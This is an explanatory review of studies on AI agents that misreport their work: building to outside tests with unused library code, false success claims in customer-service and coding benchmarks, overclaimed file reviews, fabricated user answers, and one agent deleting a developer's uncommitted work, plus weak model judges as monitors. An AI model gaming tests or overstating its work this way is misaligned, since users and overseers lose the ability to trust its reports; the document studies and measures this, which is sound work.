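An obvious remedy is to give the agent tests that it did not write. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) tried this at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. They asked two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework as a library that other programs could reuse, and explicitly told them not to deliver a single demo. They judged the result with 222 tests, which operated the table through a demo page because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it.

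In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real libraries with gaps, which passed between 148 and 189 of those tests. The agents' own tests did not cover clicking, dragging and similar behaviour. One agent considered testing in a real browser but decided its existing tests were enough.

In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the 222 tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. They did so in 11 runs, and each scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those, at least one of four main functions (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) ran on code in the demo page, and the library's version was unused or missing. A developer who installed the library would have found part of it broken or missing.

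Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing library functions with code that does nothing and repeating the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, the score for resizing stayed at 29 out of 29. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Nothing in the completion reports indicated the problem. The final message of one GPT-5.5 run listed sorting, selection and resizing among the delivered parts and reported that 222 tests had passed. The agent had written a single file of 1,758 lines but no library.

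It's hard to call this a misreading, because the requirement was in the instructions and some agents described the reusable library correctly in their own notes. Greenblatt's term "apparent-success-seeking" fits better. But the user still ends up with much the same result, an accurate test score that covers less than they asked for. An outside test helps only with what it covers, and in this experiment it may have led agents to put less effort into everything else. The Claude agent wrote ten or eleven test files per run when it had no access to the outside tests, and none when it did. The experiment had only one task and 18 runs, so it shows that this can happen but gives little idea how often.

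### Claims that the record contradicts

Honesty is simpler to test in customer service, because a database either contains a refund or doesn't. Advani analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which an agent serves a customer played by another model and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
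|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking presented a failure as a success, it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

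The telecom result is the most hopeful. In that domain the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, so a false claim is easy to expose. Advani suggests that this suppresses false success but treats it as a hypothesis, because there is only one such domain and it contains 15 cases. The labelling could also explain part of the difference, because it relied on phrases such as "successfully" and "refunded", which may be less common in conversations about a broken phone connection. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, so labelling seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

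In Advani's second data set, AppWorld, agents do chores in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and report the result in a database field. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure covers only runs in which the agent recorded a result, and only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. The models are old, with GPT-4o among the newest, so the result is a poor guide to current agents.

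#### Why a second model may not notice

Companies often use another AI model to read an agent's record and judge whether the task is finished. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with five prompts. The score was the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents hadn't seen, did not help.

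The judges appeared to treat confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with wording like "successfully processed" 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that admitted failure, regardless of what had actually happened. Hiding the closing message raised the judges' best score from 0.58 to 0.64, which fits this explanation. But confident language can't be the only cause of their errors, because they scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, where runs had no closing prose. There they seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success.

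These judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models might do better. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten newer models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to review finished code, and the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of wrong implementations, while the GPT models caught more errors but rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. The test was hard because each wrong implementation had already been submitted as finished by its author, but this is also when somebody would want a reviewer.

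Advani had more success with simple statistical detectors based on word patterns in a run. They scored about 0.83 on tasks not used in training, but only about 0.69 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Each new use would therefore need its own labelled examples.

Advani also reports that, when each method flags a tenth of the runs, a detector finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the proportion of false successes in its test set must have been over six times as large. Out of 1,000 runs, the detector would flag 100, of which 50 would be false successes, according to its reported precision. If those 50 are 72% of the total, the total is about 70. For the judge, 58 correct flags make up 13% of the total, so the total is about 450. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22%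 of those by flagging 100 runs. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 don't depend on this proportion, so they are the better comparison, and they still favour the detector.

#### Reviews that stopped early

Unlike false success, which concerns the result, an overclaim concerns the work behind it. Smyth and colleagues measured overclaims with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. They didn't break any tools or hide any files, and all the material fitted within each model's working memory. The prompt asked agents to say how they had scoped their review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

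Agents still left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, so 80.4% misled the reader. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

In all, 409 runs falsely claimed a complete review, and only 366 runs covered every file. Even if all 366 had claimed a complete review, more than half of such claims would have been false.

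Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, which shows what the false claims concealed.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.4% |
| Left a gap and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left a gap and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that somebody still had to look. Agents missed defects because they skipped some of the reading, whatever they said about it afterwards. When an agent had seen all the evidence for a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time, and otherwise only 2% of the time. A file counted as covered if the agent had read even one line of it, and 18% of the runs that covered every file had read less than half of the text.

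In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to delegate work to other agents increased the share of reviews that covered every file, but did not improve honesty about incomplete reviews. Depending on the model, the main agent failed to disclose the gaps in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete. A main agent that combines other agents' summaries may lack information about what they skipped, although the records of their work were available to check.

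#### Where a claim of success does carry information

Claims of success are more informative in some settings than in others. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden grader then checked the positions of the objects or, for a few tasks, whether a required event had occurred.

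GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, failed 20 of its 75 attempts and claimed success in three of those failures. Claude Opus 5, released in July, claimed success in 13 of its 38 failures with the researchers' own harness and 11 of its 41 failures with Anthropic's Claude Code. In some of the other failures, the agent ran out of time or actions and made no claim. Excluding those, GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of 17 failures, and Claude Opus 5 in 13 of 27 with the researchers' harness and 11 of 23 with Claude Code. The difference looks real, but the numbers are small. GPT-6 Astra also ran in a different harness, OpenAI's Codex, which may explain part of the difference. The test did not include Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic has since released.

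The next table applies the same Bayesian calculation to the studies that recorded claims after both success and failure.

| Test | Claimed success after succeeding | Claimed success after failing | Chance of success after the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard terminal tasks, ten configurations | 80.6% | 84.3% | 49% |
| Chains of coding requests, five models | 69.7% | 79.3% | 47% |
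| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | 97.3% | 34.2% | 74% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 88.2% | 26.8% | 77% |
| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 98.2% | 15.0% | 87% |

The contrast may arise because a robot task is hard to misread. If the goal is to stack some blocks, the agent can check through a camera whether they are stacked. In the terminal tasks, the goal is a set of written rules, and the agent can compare the result only with its own reading of them. This is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways, but the shared-misreading mechanism would predict this contrast.

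### How the rates translate to ordinary work

Most of the high percentages are shares of failed tasks, but a user who wants to know how much finished work is wrong needs the share of all tasks. The two are fairly close in Park's study because agents failed most of the time. Confident false completions made up 65.4% of failures and about 54% of all 3,600 runs. If an agent failed at one task in ten and the same share of its failures ended in false completions, the user would see about 6.5 of them in 100 tasks.

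The share might be different on easier tasks, because these researchers chose tasks for their difficulty. Park's team used its hardest ones, and Smyth and colleagues built large, tangled sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. That suggests easier work is safer, but Advani found the opposite in AppWorld, where false success fell from 88% of failures at the easiest level to 70% at the hardest.

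In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made a new mistake in 12.6% of the requests it submitted as finished, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Older results, such as those from AppWorld, therefore probably overstate how often current agents fail, though they may be less misleading about how agents describe their failures. Even small error rates add up when nobody checks the work. About a third of Claude Opus 5.5's 20-request chains ended with something broken. Across all ten models, only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

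Grading software can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues started with 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the same family of benchmarks that Park and Luo and colleagues used, and had to drop all of them. In 35, the grading software counted skipped tests as passes, which makes agents look more successful than they are.

These tests differed from ordinary work most in having no real user. The customers in tau2-bench were language models, and in most of the other tests the agent worked alone from written instructions. A real manager could have prevented the error by answering a question about what "lost" meant before the agent started counting. But managers also leave more out of their instructions than benchmark designers do.

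## Logs of real use: false reports and what happens when users object

Some software developers publish logs of their sessions with coding agents alongside their code. Unlike the controlled tests, these logs involve a user who wanted something specific and could object if the agent did something else. But nobody wrote down the right answer in advance. To count errors, researchers must either look for users' objections or compare the agent's report with the record of what it did, and the two methods find different errors.

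Much of the evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from developers who agreed to make their logs public. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves each conversation with the resulting code. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories (shared folders that hold a project's code and its history). About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

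Users in the Claude Code sessions pushed back after about 46% of prompts, with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Pushback is a loose measure of error because Baumann and colleagues also count users who change their minds, and because the labels for pushback, which came from a small model, matched human labels only 79% of the time.

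### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or evidently meant, and the developer had objected. They combined 5,785 sessions from an early release of SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, another tool that saves chat histories, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. GPT-5.4 read each session to identify these episodes, then made a second pass to discard any that the quoted evidence did not support.

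The second pass removed 46% of the candidates and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%. The filter is strict. In command-line sessions, it left about 5 episodes per 100 user turns, far fewer than we would expect from the raw pushback rate in SWE-chat.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
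| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories.

The second row, about 4,300 episodes, is the closest match to work on the wrong goal. In one episode, a developer wanted a whole presentation in landscape and asked why slide 2 was showing that way. The agent took the question as a complaint, changed the shape of the slides and reported the problem fixed. Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misreadings to requests that left out something important. For the rest, they found another cause in the log or none. However, the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

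Agents sometimes repeated a false report when users questioned them directly. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, the database returned an error because it had no column for IP addresses. Greenblatt, by contrast, found that agents usually admitted their work was unfinished when he asked them directly.

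In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost effort or trust but the project was not damaged. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to undo. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting the developer's uncommitted work. These severity labels are the least reliable in the study, since they matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a test sample. Developers had also already caught the errors they objected to, so these figures provide little evidence about errors that nobody catches, which were the expensive ones in the cost model.

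The log shows a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9.3%). In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

These data understate how often agents catch their own mistakes. An episode is included only if a developer objects, so the data exclude any mistake that an agent repaired before the developer saw it. The controlled tests are better evidence of self-correction, and in those tests agents repaired many of their early errors.

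#### The trend over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent per user turn. The most obvious explanation is that agents improved, but some of the fall may come from a shift towards command-line agents, which had fewer than half as many episodes per turn as agents inside a code editor.

Over the same period, false reports and broken rules made up a growing share of the episodes, while the shares of faulty code and misdiagnosis shrank. False reports did not necessarily become more common, because the total was falling. The same shift in tools could also explain some of the growth in their share, since false reports account for 26.7% of episodes on the command line and 20.4% in editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share of false reports still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Misread intent showed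 no significant trend in either setting.

Tang and colleagues, like Greenblatt, suggest that training is a cause, because it may reward working code and finished-looking answers more readily than honest reports. That would fit a trend in which code improves faster than reporting, but the trend is only weak evidence for this explanation because so much else changed in those 15 months.

### Real work behind a false "done"

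Yang and colleagues started from Tang's false reports and examined what the agents had got wrong. They kept cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it, so the errors are hard to dispute. They were able to classify 339 such claims by comparing them with the agents' records.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
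| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Saying a plugin should start normally after testing it only with a stand-in for part of the real system |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Reporting "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one component for silent audio without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Placing a new fix in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

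(A few claims belong to two categories.)

Many of these agents had done real work. In the pull-request case described earlier, the agent pushed tested changes to the wrong repository, and the user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed again under the branch name it expected, which changed nothing, and found the mistake only later.

In another case, the task was to let people choose a domain from a drop-down list. The agent changed a form and the server code behind it, the project built without errors, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place". But the web page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, which still used plain text boxes. In a third case, a user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card. The agent edited a list on the settings page but reported that the message would show on the card.

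A successful build does little to reveal this kind of mistake, because the project would build whichever component the agent had edited. The user discovers the mistake by looking at the page they wanted changed.

#### What it took to sort out

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 cases from the delivery of the false report to the last activity that dealt with it.

| Follow-up per case | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
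|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 3 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 19 | 35.2 | 85.8 |
| Recorded response and execution time | 5.6 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The medians, three messages and less than six minutes, describe the typical repair better than the means, which a few long repairs pull up. The times include only periods when the agent was responding or running tools. They exclude the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user would be reading, testing and working out what had gone wrong, so the figures leave out most of the review burden. They also cover only errors that users caught in the logs, so in the cost model they apply to the quick repair and not to an error found weeks later.

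Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of the messages they sent while dealing with a false report, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Without the first complaint, the figure was still 31%. Some of this dissatisfaction must be annoyance at broken software, which users would have felt even if the agent had described the software honestly.

### Reports that nobody had to challenge

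All the cases so far begin with an objection. To find out how common false claims are in general, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each of the 435 that had a suitable one. One researcher labelled each report by comparing it with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second verified the labels.

Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. A claim counted as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it clearly went further than they did, so a missing test was not enough by itself. Unresolved claims did not count against a report, so the figure may be too low. But one wrong number in a long, otherwise accurate report was enough to include it, so 37% is not the share of tasks that went wrong.

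#### An automatic check

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It looks for the kinds of error found in the admitted cases and has no access to anything that happened after the report. On 2,356 claims from the random sample, they compared it with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

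| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 (combined score over both classes) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll" when the code loaded each new page through a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, but the simple request did not. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file.

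This result is more encouraging than Advani's, in which model judges did little better than chance at spotting false success. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model, and it also had an easier question to answer. FaithDetector checks whether the record supports a particular sentence, while Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task was finished. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so the true accuracy could be somewhat lower.

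#### Severe overselling

A third analysis, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, also started from whole sessions instead of complaints. The AI research lab posted it on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, and it covers 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the lab's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had oversold its work, meaning that a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the record supported. A misleading message counted even if the agent corrected it later.

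Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each severe verdict. It argued as strongly as it could that no overselling had happened, then decided whether the verdict should stand.

| Sessions | Number | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
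| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 1.8% figure therefore applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. Across both groups, the rates are about 22% for any overselling and 1.1% for severe cases.

In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool was broken and returned an empty answer to each of its sixteen questions. The agent made up all sixteen answers, wrote them into a file of decisions and gave the user a summary that presented them as the user's own. The user, who had never seen the questions, was baffled. In a mild case, which the judge found borderline, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. The user could check that claim by glancing at the menu.

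It isn't clear why overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in the lab's own sessions. The tasks, the models and the way people wrote their instructions may all have differed. The gap suggests that these percentages aren't fixed properties of coding agents. The SWE-chat figures also mostly describe Claude Opus 4.6, which was used in 3,741 of the sessions and which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

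### Why 37%, 23% and 2% do not conflict

The three best-known figures from these studies look like rival estimates of how often agents misreport their work. They have different denominators.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Needs an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2% | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports from random sessions | No |
| 22.6% | Episodes in which the agent misreported its work | 16,118 episodes of pushback | Yes |
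| 1.8% | Sessions with severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | No |

The 22.6% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often reports are false. If agents stopped breaking developers' rules, most of the episodes in the largest category would disappear and the share for false reports would rise, even if agents wrote the same reports.

The 1.8% covers only severe overselling. For overselling of any severity, the SWE-chat rate is 34.7%, close to the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because Transluce examined every message in a session, which should raise its figure, but also excused claims too minor to affect the user's plans, which should lower it. Both samples come from SWE-chat, so their agreement is not evidence that the rate would hold for other users.

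Combining the studies gives a rough estimate of how many false reports go unchallenged. The 22.6% amounts to about 3,640 complaints in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contain one. If 37% of sessions contain an unfaithful report, users raised no recorded objection in at least half of those sessions. This assumes that the two samples are comparable and that Tang's filter discarded few real complaints, and neither assumption is safe. Some users also have good reason to stay silent, because a wrong count in a to-do list may not be worth a message.

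### The errors that users accept

The main weakness of this evidence is that two of the samples include only errors that users noticed. Tang's sample is limited to episodes in which the user objected, and the admitted cases that Yang and colleagues classified are limited to those in which the user objected and the agent admitted the error. Both samples therefore leave out wrong-goal work that the user accepted.

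This probably distorts the data on misreadings more than the data on most other errors. The developer in the earlier example, who asked for pagination, objected because there was no way to turn to the next page. A manager who receives the number 420 has no similar sign that something is wrong. So the 26.95% for misread intent mainly covers misreadings that users could notice, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents misread their users.

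Chat logs suggest that users may not object to a large share of failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One of the most common patterns was what they call the silent mismatch, in which ChatGPT gives a plausible answer to a different goal from the user's and neither side flags it.

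The 79% overstates how often people overlook errors, because most of the conversations had only one user message, which left no chance to object in the chat. Among longer conversations, the figure was 50%. The data also came from chats with old models, not from agents at work. Potts and Sudhof repeated the analysis with newer models and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But they used only single-message conversations, where nearly all failures are invisible because the user never replies.

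User satisfaction can also mislead researchers. Baumann and colleagues had a model score each SWE-chat session for success, and 87.5% of sessions received at least 50 out of 100. The scoring instructions gave heavy weight to how the session ended, and counted it as a good sign if the user was satisfied or moved on to a new topic, so a manager who thanked the agent for the 420 would raise the session's score.

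SWE-chat also misses failures at the other extreme, where a user gives up and throws everything away, because those sessions never reach the public log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions had ended this way and were scored zero, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9.

The random sample of 435 reports partly solves the problem. It includes false claims whether or not anyone objected, and the researchers could compare each report with both the user's request and the agent's actions. They could therefore catch an agent that edited the wrong component and said the job was done, even if the user believed it.

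But the comparison depends on what the user wrote. If a request has two reasonable readings and the report accurately describes work on one of them, as with the 420, nothing in the log contradicts the report. FaithDetector has the same limitation, and Transluce explicitly excuses errors that the agent lacked the knowledge to report. To count those cases, researchers would have to go back to satisfied users and ask what they had meant.

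## Experiments on people: who notices a silent defect

When a developer in a chat log raises no objection, either the work was correct or the developer missed an error, and the log rarely shows which. In a lab experiment, researchers can plant an error and see whether anyone finds it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, building functions a gym might use to manage its classes and members. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it, and they could reopen the written requirements at any time. They had to run and pass a set of hidden tests before handing in each function. They were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

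In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, the code had a silent defect: it broke one of the requirements but passed the hidden tests. In the other two, the failure was visible because the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. After the third task, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), a little under the 44% needed for review to be worthwhile in the earlier cost model. One task has no usable data. Dissanayake and colleagues give no rate for visible failures, but write that participants readily identified them. Such a rate would mean little anyway, because participants couldn't submit a function until the tests passed.

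| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by | Mean confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Machine status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
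| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The 39% is an average over these six defects, and another six could easily have produced a very different figure. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on class times, which had the hardest defect, and only 6.1 on member charges, so haste doesn't seem to be why they missed it. The class times defect may have been harder to find because it shows up only if someone tries two classes that meet at exactly ten o'clock, whereas the word "refund" in the requirements for member charges suggests a test.

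### Where the checking broke down

Few participants accepted the code without checking it. Dissanayake and colleagues put each participant's messages, test inputs and edits into a timeline and worked out how far each participant got in checking the code.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Contained a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the requirements | 40 |
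| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two other tasks, participants fixed the defect without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The biggest drop is from 65 to 40, and the member-charges task helps to explain it. The function had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. A cancelled charge should count for nothing, while a refund should reduce the total. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With invented amounts, three tests would come out like this:

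| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test exposes the fault. Rerunning the example in the brief could miss it, and so could the second test, even though that test is sensible and concerns the requirements.

Many participants never reached the second test. They reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to "check" its solution without telling it what to look for. One had the agent write tests and then ran them. That can work, but an agent that has misread a rule is likely to write tests based on the same misreading, as in Park's cases.

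Of the 43 misses, 29 came from tasks in which the participant never checked a risk specific to the requirements. When participants did check one, they then fixed the defect in 26 of 40 tasks, compared with 2 of 31 when they did not. Better programmers presumably also think of better tests, so telling people where to look would probably help less than this gap suggests.

In five tasks, participants didn't recognise the defect even though they had produced output that exposed it. The paper doesn't explain why, but the refund example suggests a possible reason, because a total of $50 looks reasonable to someone who hasn't worked out that it should be zero.

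Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often in both rounds (in 33 of 36 tasks in the first and 32 of 35 in the second), but in the second round more of the checks were relevant, and participants understood the results better. When their own evidence exposed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

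Participants may have improved partly because they saw their results between rounds. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice could also explain some of the improvement. People who use agents at work seldom get such regular feedback on whether the results were correct.

### What people think of their own checking

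After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed the defect (79%), they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after participants saw their first-round results.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings are useful only for comparing the same person's checks, since people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. Finding a bug may also convince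 people that they had been thorough.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing and retesting the code, so it doesn't follow that another five minutes of checking would have found the missed defects.

An experiment in which participants had nothing to repair gives a better idea of how much extra time noticing a defect takes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by older OpenAI models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and stops the program if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people could review a few assertions instead of a whole program.

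The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not they judged correctly. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

At these rates, a programmer's approval is fairly weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of the assertions are correct to begin with, approval raises the chance that a given one is correct from 50% to about 59%. The agents' own claims of success on hard technical work were weaker evidence, leaving the chance at 47% to 49%, though the tasks were very different.

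One of the functions returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but required repeats whenever the first list contained them. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

The pattern was reversed for another function, where 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one, so participants weren't just approving everything. The overall gap also surprised Kaufman and colleagues, who had designed the experiment to test something else, so a replication would be useful. The gap does fit well with the results on silent defects.

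The researchers had set out to test whether a comment in plain English would help. They expected it to, but even comments that matched the assertion exactly brought no significant improvement. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no comment. Such a comment is much like "The answer is 420", which is true but leaves out what the agent counted.

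#### Does skill help?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because participants rated their own skill, and only six rated themselves as beginners and seven as advanced. Participants who often delegated work to agents were no better at catching defects than those who rarely did.

Kaufman and colleagues had more participants and found no sign that experience or skill in Python affected accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because advanced programmers have more chance to benefit from their skill when choosing tests and running code than when judging whether a single line is right. But the evidence for an effect of skill in the first experiment is weak enough that the result might be due to chance.

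More worryingly, the less experienced participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were not correspondingly less confident. One participant, possibly from this group, admitted to not following all of the code but understood what the output should be, and accepted the solution after running the test cases. An agent can produce work that its user couldn't have written and can't really assess, and the user may not feel any less sure of it.

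### Alertness after a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make participants more careful in the next task. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The suggested explanation is that a failure puts people on their guard and one success relaxes them again.

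The difference was statistically significant, even after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 tasks came from just six people. The drop to 9% is also hard to explain. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it about 39% of the time, so if a failure made people more alert and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about that level. The six people may have been unusually weak or tired, especially as the silent defect always came last in their rounds. A warning could explain only the small rise from 39% to 50%.

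The idea that success makes people less watchful is much older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over routine work, the people supervising it lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely, which they called complacency, and that people can lose track of what a highly automated system is doing. Dissanayake and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own results. If they are right, the 39% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. A third of their tasks contained a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Someone whose agent gets 19 tasks in 20 right has much less reason to be, and may pay little attention to the one it gets wrong.

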